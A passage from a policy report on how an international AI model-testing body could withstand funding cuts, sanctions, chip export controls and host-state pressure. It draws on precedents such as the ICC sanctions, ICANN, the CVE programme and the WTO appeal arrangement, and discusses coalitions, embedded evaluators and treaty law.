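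The UN agreement also requires American authorities to treat the UN's electricity and water needs in a shortage as equal to those of essential government agencies. That is enough for an office building, but a testing body with its own AI chips would need a large grid connection, which the local power company might delay for years. The body would also be vulnerable through its local staff, who often have fewer privileges than foreign colleagues and whose security clearances the host may control.

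A headquarters agreement also does little to make private companies serve the organisation. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, has such an agreement with the Netherlands. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) warned that Dutch banks might still drop the court for fear of American fines.

A meeting is the easiest thing to move. The International Criminal Court's members had planned to hold their 2026 assembly at the UN in New York, but American visa restrictions and sanctions threatened to keep some participants out. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, which represents campaign groups, proposed moving the whole assembly to The Hague or holding only the election of judges in New York (*Safeguarding Civil Society Participation at ASP25*). The assembly's leaders chose The Hague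 on 28 September, according to Libnanews' *CPI*, and the meeting opened there nine weeks later.

Founders of a testing body could prepare for a larger move through the headquarters agreement, in which the host would promise a year's notice before ending the agreement and allow the body to take its chips and data abroad. They could also choose a host that has no leading AI developer to protect. Neither step would physically stop a determined government, but the agreement would make a breach obvious and give the other members a legal claim.

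### The internet's naming system after 2016

A government can give up formal control over a shared system and still have legal power over the organisation that runs it. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the internet's *root zone*, the master list that computers use to find addresses ending in .com, .uk and so on. Until 2016, ICANN did this under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve every change.

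In 2014 the department offered to give up this role if internet companies, engineers, users and governments could agree on a replacement that governments did not run. They spent two years designing one that lets groups representing these interests reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. Four American states asked a court to stop the handover but failed, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

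The American government therefore lost its power to approve changes, but ICANN is still a Californian corporation without the immunities of an international organisation. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to stop a private-equity firm from buying the organisation that runs .org, and ICANN did so two weeks later. ICANN must also obey American sanctions and may need a licence to deal with customers in some countries.

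Copies give the naming system some protection. Twelve organisations run the servers that publish the root zone. Nine are American and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The servers have more than a thousand copies around the world. If an American order stopped ICANN from working, operators elsewhere could go on publishing the last version of the root zone, but they would still have to agree on who could change it.

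An AI testing body set up as a charity or company could start work sooner than one created by treaty but, like ICANN, it would be subject to the courts and sanctions of the country where it was registered.

### Dues, arrears and caps

*Assessed contributions* are amounts that members owe under an agreed formula, often based on the size of their economies. With *voluntary contributions*, each government decides how much to give and often what the money is for. Assessed contributions are more predictable, although a government can still refuse to pay. A UN member that owes two full years of dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. International judges have recognised a duty to pay, but other members cannot seize the money.

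Voluntary contributions often pay for things a body cannot do without. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2025) finds that three voluntary funds for computing and security, which paid for software licences and replacement hardware, were running down, and concludes that the regular budget will have to take over these costs. A testing body should pay for its evaluators, chips and security from its regular budget from the start, and use voluntary contributions for extra projects.

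A cap on any one member's share limits the damage if it stops paying. The United States paid almost 40% of the UN's regular budget in 1946. The members later cut the maximum to 25%, and since 2001 it has been 22%. Losing even a capped share can be serious, as it was for UNESCO in 2011, but the agency then attracted other donors. When the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave again, UNESCO put the American share at about 8% of its total funds.

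However, a cap requires the other members to pay more from the beginning. It may also leave a testing body unable to afford enough computing power, if the richest member would otherwise have paid for it.

### When a single funder nearly let the CVE catalogue lapse

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) assigns ID numbers to publicly known software flaws so that security teams everywhere know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA is separate from CAISI, which tests AI.

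On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government funding would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The $57.8 million contract had an option to continue until 16 March 2026 (The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*).

Nobody has shown that the US government wanted to stop the catalogue. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, said the problem had been contract administration, not funding. That is hard to reconcile with the statement by MITRE's Yosry Barsoum that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. Either way, a programme used worldwide came within hours of losing its only funder, and its users outside the US had no say.

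Existing records were public and easy to copy, so a lapse would mainly have affected new numbers and corrections. People who depended on the catalogue quickly proposed three alternatives:

- Members of the CVE board announced a non-profit foundation that was ready to take over the programme, as Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reports.
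- A Luxembourg security centre, CIRCL, launched a decentralised system called GCVE, in which approved organisations issue their own numbers without asking a central office.
- The EU opened its own vulnerability database later in 2025.

GCVE kept the old numbers usable by giving each organisation that issues numbers its own prefix and reserving the prefix 0 for everything in the American catalogue (*Global CVE Allocation System Announced*, 2025). In January 2026 the project added a public database, which CIRCL and the EU fund together (GCVE, 2026). The danger is that two organisations may number the same flaw separately. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch*, Natalie Page of the security company Talion welcomed the system but warned that it must not confuse people who track flaws by their CVE numbers.

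The original programme also survived. In January 2026 officials told the CVE board there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article reposted on longform.social. But the board could not see the terms of the new contract (ChannelNews, *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*). In June, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). A law would make an accidental lapse less likely, but the catalogue would still depend on the American government.

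### How long would a reserve last?

Suppose a testing body spends $40 million a year. One government pays 25% of this, or $10 million, and the body has a reserve of $20 million, enough to cover six months of spending. If that government stops paying and everyone else pays on time, the reserve can fill the gap for two years.

The time a reserve lasts is the number of months of spending it holds divided by the share of income lost. A reserve holding six months of spending would therefore last 24 months if a quarter of income disappeared (6 ÷ 0.25 = 24).

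| Share of the budget lost | Missing each year | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $6 million | 40 months |
| 25% | $10 million | 24 months |
| 40% | $16 million | 15 months |
| 100% | $40 million | 6 months |

Two years should be enough to find new donors, change the formula for dues or make orderly cuts. To replace the missing $10 million permanently, the other members would have to raise their combined payments from $30 million to $40 million, an increase of one third. If the body cut its spending by $4 million instead, the reserve would last 40 months.

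The reserve could run out much sooner if members pay late. If the remaining members paid only in July, the body would have no income for six months and spend the whole $20 million by the end of June. The ICC has a working capital fund and a contingency fund, which its members finance separately from the annual budget (ICC's *Assessed Contributions for 2025*). A testing body could also keep one fund for late payments and another for the loss of a contributor.

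The members must also let the body keep what it saves. In January 2026 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, complained about a rule that made the UN credit members with unspent budget money, even when it was unspent because other members had never paid it. A rule like this can drain a reserve just when the body needs it.

An *endowment* is a fund whose capital stays invested while the organisation spends the returns. It would give a testing body more independence, but it would require a lot of money. If the body could safely spend 4% a year, it would need $250 million to replace the contributor that provides 25% of its budget, and $1 billion to cover the whole budget. Governments that hesitate over $40 million a year are unlikely to provide $1 billion at the start. The endowment would also have to be held where the government it was meant to guard against could not freeze it.

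### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States is not one of the ICC's 125 member states, so it has no vote in the court's assembly and pays no dues. But the court has relied on American software and on banks that need access to the dollar, and the US government has used this dependence to pressure it.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned, and he then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped its services to the court, according to TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*, but that denial does not settle what happened to Khan's own account.

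Sanctions on individuals also affected their private lives. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, said she lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada (Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*). An evaluator who expected the same treatment might decide not to sign a critical report, even if the testing body could keep operating.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. American people and companies now need a licence to deal with it. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) notes that the ban covers foreign branches of American companies but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The ban also applies to American citizens wherever they live, so a testing body facing similar sanctions would have to consider the nationalities of its employees as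 well as its suppliers.

The US Treasury issued four exceptions to the sanctions on the International Criminal Court on the same day. One allows salaries, rent, members' dues and other routine business until 7 April 2027. Another allows cloud services, data storage, cybersecurity and office software, with no end date. It does not allow exports that American law otherwise restricts, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. Peter Harrell, a sanctions expert at Georgetown University, thinks the software exception is meant to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology. The fear of losing customers may therefore restrain a supplier state more than the court's legal arguments do.

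The court had been preparing for at least 17 months. It replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from a German state-owned company. By December 2026 it had finished moving to a new digital working system. It also paid staff part of their salaries in advance and ended a contract with a French insurer (Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*).

The court's change of software looks affordable. Its draft budget for 2027 sets aside just over €1 million for software from outside the United States and €140,000 for advice, according to Kommersant's *МУС потратит €1 млн на замену программного обеспечения из-за санкций США*. Together that is about 0.6% of the €195.3 million the court has asked for. These figures exclude earlier spending and the time staff needed to learn the new system.

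Banking has been harder to replace. By early December the court had received more than 95% of its members' dues for the year, but some banks refused to process its payments. The court's registrar told members that the law did not necessarily forbid banks to process them, but that the banks considered the risk too high (ABC Color's *La CPI pide una “solución bancaria soberana” ante rechazo por bancos* (2026)). Japan, the largest contributor, agreed to pay its 2027 dues early, which would cover nearly two months of spending (UA.News' *ICC President Akane to urge states to support court after US sanctions*), but the court can use that money only if it can get it out of its account.

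Diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's funds. Supporters also want the EU to use its *blocking statute*, which can forbid European companies from obeying particular foreign sanctions. According to IO+, this probably wouldn't persuade banks, because an American penalty could cost them far more than a European one.

The court is still working and opened the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte on 30 November. But one project to provide medical care to victims is more than a year late because a partner pulled out over the sanctions, according to AP's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*. The court's mandate is also under pressure. A diplomat told Reuters that members are discussing an idea that would exempt soldiers on international missions from prosecution (*International Criminal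 Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026)). It is too early to call the court's defences a success, because the exception for routine business runs until April.

### A testing body that needs American chips

A testing body would depend on American suppliers more than the ICC does. Office software has good substitutes, but the best AI chips come mostly from American companies, and three American firms hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market. Even if a developer handed over a model despite its home state's influence, the testers would still need chips or cloud servers to run it.

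The US government could disrupt the body's work without sanctioning it. The Commerce Department could tell a chip company by private letter that it needed a licence to supply the body, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Chips the body already owned would probably keep working, though it might lose repairs and software updates. If the body rented computing power from an American cloud company, it could lose access to all of it on the day of an order. An exception like the one for the ICC's software might not help, since it is unclear whether renting hundreds of AI chips would count as an ordinary cloud service.

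Owning some chips is therefore safer than renting them all. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, 512 of them would cost $16 million, or $4 million a year if they lasted four years. The body could rent more for unusually large tests and keep its own chips for work that must not stop. It would still have to replace its chips eventually, because new models may need newer ones.

The costs below are rough assumptions for the same body with a $40 million budget.

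| Defence | Extra cost a year | Main protection | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full second site with 512 chips | $7 million | Loss of the host or building | New chips from the same supplier |
| Two sites with 256 chips each | $2.5 million | Loss of the host, at half capacity | New chips from the same supplier |
| Second cloud or chip supplier | $1 million | Loss of one company | An order that covers both suppliers |
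| Copies of tests and results in three countries | $0.2 million | Loss of past work | The ability to run new tests |

A full second site costs $7 million ($4 million for chips, $2 million for staff and $1 million for the building and power). That is 17.5% of the budget, which the members might prefer to spend on evaluators. Splitting the same 512 chips between two countries is much cheaper. If one site closed, tests would take longer, but the body could still run the most urgent ones. This works only if both sites have trained staff and already hold the software and data, so the body should practise running a full test from each site alone.

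A second supplier helps less if the same government controls both. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an American order stops any given supplier. The chance of losing two suppliers in the same year would be 0.25% if the risks were independent, but 5% if one order covered both. The body would do better to combine an American cloud company with a European one that already owns its chips.

Using Chinese chips would reduce dependence on the United States but create dependence on China. The US Commerce Department also warned in 2025 that using some of Huawei's AI chips might break American export rules. Engineers would have to adapt the testing software, then check that both kinds of chips gave the same scores.

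Stored copies are the cheapest defence and the first a body can put in place. Keeping 100 terabytes in each of three countries would cost about $72,000 a year at $20 per terabyte per month, and the rest of the $0.2 million would pay for someone to maintain and check the copies. The copies should include the test questions, software, logs and results, and any open models the body has tested. If the body lost its chips, another institute could repeat old tests or continue the work on its own machines.

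The body could guard against leaks of secret test questions by encrypting them and dividing the key among five members so that any three could rebuild it. No single government could then read the questions with its part alone, and three governments would have to withhold theirs to block access.

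## Can the willing carry on without the objector?

When one government blocks shared work, the others can continue it under a separate agreement. Governments did this after the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeal court in 2019, and again after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024. Both replacements work, mainly because they needed little that the objecting government controlled. A coalition that wanted to test American models without American support would start from a weaker position.

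### The WTO's replacement appeal court

The WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, had seven members, and three of them heard each case. By mid-December 2019 the American block on appointments had left it with only one.

American officials said the judges had overreached, created new rights and ruled on issues neither side had raised, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020). The officials also complained that reverse consensus left no check on bad rulings.

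The loss of the appeal court also weakened the lower panels. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and with no judges to hear it, an appeal never ends. A government that loses a case can therefore escape the ruling by appealing "into the void", as trade diplomats call it. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

The European Union and 15 other WTO members got round the problem by using Article 25 of the organisation's dispute rules, which lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in effect since 30 April 2020, members promise in advance to arbitrate appeals in disputes with one another. Three arbitrators from a standing pool hear each case. Their award binds both sides without a decision by the full WTO membership,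 so the United States cannot block it.

The MPIA had 34 participants by March 2026, according to the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). With the EU's 27 countries counted separately, that is 61 of the WTO's 166 members. They include China, Japan and Britain, but not the United States, India or Indonesia. The arrangement covered 57.6% of world trade in June 2025, when it had 57 members, according to the European Commission's *Multilateral trading order strengthened as UK joins interim appeals system* (2025).

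The arrangement has produced few awards, but one settled a dispute between major rivals, the EU and China. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU in a case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

The MPIA cannot hear an appeal involving an outsider unless the outsider agrees. Türkiye, which is not a member, agreed in 2022 to arbitrate a dispute with the EU over medicines. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate with trade measures against governments that refuse arbitration and instead appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Staying outside is therefore risky, at least for countries that sell a lot to Europe.

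The arrangement is supposed to end when the Appellate Body works again, but Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect that to take years. Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, describes reform of the dispute system as reduced to a "footnote" at the ministers' meeting of March 2026. Founders of a temporary body should probably give it rules and money that could last a decade.

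### The North Korea sanctions panel

The UN Security Council set up its panel on North Korea in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test. The panel eventually had eight experts, including one from each of the Council's five permanent members. They investigated illegal oil deliveries, arms sales and cyber thefts, and the Council renewed their mandate every year.

On 28 March 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for another renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Russia had wanted an expiry date for the sanctions. By then the panel was also looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The veto ended the panel's monitoring but not the sanctions, which stay in force until the Council decides to lift them.

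In October 2024, eleven governments announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. They published their first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. The UN panel would have struggled to publish the same text, because the panel included a Russian expert and tried to reach consensus on its reports. A second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024.

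The Security Council called on all states to cooperate with the panel, but the team has no UN mandate and cannot invoke that call. It has no member from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and North Korea calls it unlawful. Much of its evidence comes from its members' intelligence agencies and is hard for outsiders to check.

| | WTO appeals | North Korea monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Membership before | All WTO members | A UN panel acting for the Security Council |
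| Membership after | 61 of 166 WTO members | 11 governments |
| Power kept | Binding rulings among participants | Investigating and publishing |
| Power lost | Hearing appeals that involve unwilling outsiders | A UN mandate and the claim to cooperation that came with it |
| Access to evidence | Little changed, since both sides submit their case | Good from members, poor from Russia and China |

Neither the United States at the WTO nor Russia at the UN could cut off the replacement's main source of evidence. In the UN case, which concerned North Korea, the United States is one of the replacement's main sources.

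### A rule that lets some members go ahead

The EU's treaties let some members go ahead without the rest through a procedure called *enhanced cooperation*. At least nine member states must take part, and the Council must find that the EU as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable time. The Council can then authorise the group, usually by qualified majority and with the European Parliament's consent. The group may use the EU's institutions, but its laws bind only the participants, who normally pay for the work. Other member states can join later.

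Spain and Italy opposed a single EU patent because it favoured English, French and German. The other 25 member states got permission to proceed in 2011, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected Spain and Italy's challenge in 2013. Italy joined in 2015. But the patent also depended on a new court with its own treaty, and the system did not open until June 2023.

The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, opened in 2021 with 22 of the 27 member states. It had no powers inside Hungary or Poland, although both received a lot of EU money. Enhanced cooperation lets willing states go ahead without an objector, but it gives them no authority on the objector's territory.

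If the EU wanted its own testing laboratory and one government blocked the money, nine willing governments could use the procedure to ask to build it together. Before EU leaders met to discuss AI in November 2026, Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had separately proposed a team of independent evaluators with security clearance.

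The imaginary ten-member testing body could have a similar rule. Any four members could use its staff, software and methods for a test the others did not want, as long as they paid for it and put only their own names on the report. They would not have to spend a year setting up a new organisation, and the objector could not claim that anyone had tested the model on its behalf.

### The coalitions forming around AI

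Finland and Norway's September 2026 call is the most likely basis for a coalition on AI testing. The two countries called for mandatory testing before release and suggested an institution that would also set standards and "enable verification". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

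Five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the president of the European Commission). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The group therefore began without the home countries of the leading developers or Britain, which has the Network's best-known testing institute.

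Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested to the group that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. They would share near misses as well as harm, as the aviation industry does. This is a sensible first project for a coalition without the main developers, because hospitals, banks and ministries that use the models can report failures themselves. Experts from the participating countries are to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

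The two largest AI powers have different reasons for staying out. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to set up a hotline for dangerous AI incidents, but ruled out closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China accepts a role for the UN but wants a "consensus-based" framework, which would presumably give it a veto.

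The United States and China are also building their own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. In November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). One of the nine, the United Arab Emirates, had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Members with ties to both camps could carry messages between them, but Washington could also press those members to weaken the coalition's work.

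France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Its signatories include six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but the US government did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

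OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised to permit some independent testing, although their home government has made no such promise. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that it is unclear how anyone would enforce this. The promise still gives foreign testers something to cite if a company refuses them. The companies probably would not keep it if they received an American order, or even a firm request like the one in September.

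Two other efforts aim for agreement among nearly everyone. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Both proposals could bring the United States and China into the same negotiations, but the G20 usually works by consensus, so either country could weaken or delay the compact.

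Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objects to seeking a new worldwide agreement because it will take years while companies carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the American government should enforce their existing laws against developers now. This is a strong argument for the EU, which already has a law to enforce, but it offers less to smaller countries such as Kenya or Singapore, which gain more from sharing testers and evidence.

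### A model of their own

A coalition could also stop depending on foreign developers by building an advanced model itself. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose this for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could pool their chips, researchers and data. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

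The member governments would be the home states of the new model, so they could test it at every stage without asking Washington. Their testers would learn how developers train and safeguard a frontier model, which is hard to learn from outside. If the model were good enough, the governments could also offer American testers access to it in exchange for access to American models.

Cost is the main obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They put the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. They argue that clever design can make up for part of the gap, as it did for China's DeepSeek. But the partnership would probably still need American chips, and it would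 learn little from its own model about the dangers of someone else's.

### Making market access depend on testing

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting pressure on the objector through trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, and each country would have to hold its developers to agreed minimum standards to qualify. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs.

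Domestic regulators would deal with the developers, so a government would not have to show its companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. Members could also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. They suggest that a small group could start the system and admit others later.

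The method works best when the founders have the largest markets. The Financial Action Task Force, on which the proposal is partly modeled, can press countries to act against money laundering because banks in the United States, Europe and Japan pay attention to its lists. An AI coalition without the United States would have a smaller market to deny access to. A ban on goods whose supply chains involve American AI would also be almost impossible to enforce now, because companies everywhere use American models to write software and design products.

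The coalition could more easily enforce a narrower condition, under which developers may sell a model in its countries only after its testers have examined it. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion, a quarter of them in those countries, would lose up to $5 billion a year by refusing, far more than the AI Office's largest possible fine. It would therefore have a strong reason to ask its own government to allow the test.

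But if the company still refused, the coalition's own users would lose the model, as with an EU recall, so the threat is more credible when they can switch to a model nearly as good. The threat also has no force while a developer sells a model only in its home country, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1.

The coalition might have more leverage over chips than over models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Call. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over their export too. The Netherlands has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip supply chains, and using its leverage would risk a serious dispute with its most important ally.

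Canadian policy advisers say one mid-sized country can do little alone. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, one said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser saw this as a reason to form a coalition.

### A network instead of a central body

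In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the testing that Finland and Norway want but is wary of a single new institution. He would build expertise in many countries and connect it through common standards, secure ways to share information and accreditation for capable laboratories. A tester in Nairobi might notice failures in local languages or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

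His precedent comes from internet security. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was disorganised. Specialists then set up emergency teams in many countries and companies. Since 1990 a forum called FIRST has connected these teams without directing them.

A network of this kind has no headquarters to close and no single budget to block, and the existing Network has already run joint tests without the United States. But testers of closed models depend on the developers for access, whereas a security team can examine an attack on its own computers. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. His plan includes "pathways to controlled model access", but the developers' home government could still block them.

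A central body would be better at negotiating for access to models, since one institution speaking for 30 countries is harder to ignore than 30 institutes asking separately. Governments could negotiate access together and leave the tests to national institutes. If the negotiations failed, the institutes could still test the models they already had access to.

### What could a coalition test without the developers' home states?

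Open-weight models would be the easiest to test, because anyone can download them. Testers can remove the safeguards, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and repeat the test in several countries. No government can switch off a copy that testers already have, so the coalition should download each important model on the day it is released.

These tests are most useful for judging what criminals can do, since criminals can download the same files. They are a poorer guide to the best closed models, which Abecassis and colleagues estimate are about three months ahead in some abilities but more than six months ahead in general. They also warn that governments may stop developers from releasing open models once these become dangerous enough. Testing after release also comes too late to prevent misuse, since nobody can recall the files. To test the best open models before release, the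 coalition would mostly have to ask Chinese developers for access.

Once a closed model is on sale, testers can buy access to it, measure its abilities, try to get round its safeguards and compare it with earlier versions. However, the developer may forbid some of these tests in its terms of use, close a tester's account or change the model without notice. The safeguards may also hide what the underlying model could do for someone who stole it. Testers could also lose access overnight, as every Fable 5 user did in June 2026.

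The coalition is most likely to get to test a model before release when the developer is based in a member country or badly needs to sell there. France could require Mistral to cooperate, and Canada could do the same with Cohere. An American company that earned much of its income in Europe might also agree if the US government did not forbid it. A company with few European customers, or one that kept its best model for its own use, would have little reason to cooperate.

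A coalition could therefore test most models the public uses, usually after release. It would be weakest on unreleased American models, which are probably the ones governments most want to know about.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have started to get the access that governments lack. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work jointly with each, and can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

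An evaluator inside a company can see more than a government tester with two weeks of remote access to a finished model. It may be able to examine models that the company never releases, and no group of governments has to vote on the test. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

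But an evaluator's access depends on a contract with the company it evaluates. If a developer disliked a report, it could decline to renew the contract or offer a narrower one, and an evaluator that relied on that access might soften its conclusions. Having several evaluators examine each company would reduce this risk, and so would funding them from sources other than the developers.

The home government can interfere as well. An order like the one in June, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, would shut out any non-American evaluator. The Commerce Department might also try to restrict what American evaluators could tell foreign governments about a model. An embedded evaluator therefore protects a coalition better against a reluctant company than against the American government.

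The evaluators have no duty to answer a foreign government's questions either. A coalition could pay them to include its own tests and accept their reports as evidence if the evaluators followed the Network's methods. It would still need its own staff to check the work, because it could not tell from a published summary whether the most worrying result had been left out.

The contracts should also require each evaluator to state every month whether it still has full access. If a company or government restricted that access and forbade the evaluator to reveal it, the monthly statements would have to stop or change, and testers in other countries would know that something was wrong.

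## What limits does the law set?

A shared testing body must work within international law, which governs what states owe one another. EU law and national constitutions restrict how far governments can hand over their powers, and export controls let a company's home state forbid it to cooperate. The founding treaty can address some of these limits, but a majority vote alone can't remove any of them.

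### Consent and withdrawal

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980) sets out the basic rules on treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no rights or duties for a state outside it unless that state consents, and the state must accept any duty in writing. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

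If nine governments gave a joint body the right to test every advanced model in the world, the United States would have no legal obligation to that body. The nine governments could still set conditions for selling models in their own countries.

Members have similar protection against later changes. Under Article 40, an amendment binds only the members that accept it, unless the treaty has a different rule. If founders want seven of ten members to be able to change the testing criteria for everyone, all ten have to agree to that rule at the start. Article 41 is more helpful to a willing majority because it lets some members change a treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid this, the other members keep their rights, and the change fits the treaty's purpose.

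A member can leave if the treaty allows it or if all the other members consent. Under Article 56, a treaty without an exit clause gives no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the member must give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN took the view that North Korea could not leave unless every other party agreed, and North Korea later resumed submitting reports. The World Health Organization's constitution has no exit clause either, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. It gave that notice in January 2025.

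Leaving out an exit clause could keep a reluctant member in a testing body, but it might also deter that government from joining. A long notice period looks more useful. In the earlier example of a body that spends $40 million a year, a government that pays a quarter of the budget would owe another $20 million during a two-year notice period. If it paid, the body's reserve could then replace its contributions for two more years.

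The Convention also protects the members that stay. If a treaty needed eight ratifications to take effect and membership later fell from ten to seven, the treaty would normally continue (Article 55). A member can usually withdraw only from the whole treaty, so it usually cannot drop a promise of access to models and remain a member.

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. If the United States had agreed by treaty to let the body test American models, its export controls would not justify a refusal. The other members could unanimously suspend the treaty with the United States if the breach were serious enough, but suspension would not give them access to the model.

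### What powers can a testing body claim?

In September 1948 a Zionist armed group killed the UN's mediator, Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted to claim compensation from the state responsible, but its Charter did not mention such a power. The International Court of Justice found in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that the UN could bring the claim. It held that an organisation has the powers in its founding text and also those that are "essential to the performance of its duties". The judges reasoned that the UN could not do its job if 58 foreign ministries had to act together each time, and that its staff should not have to depend on their own governments for protection, because this could compromise their independence.

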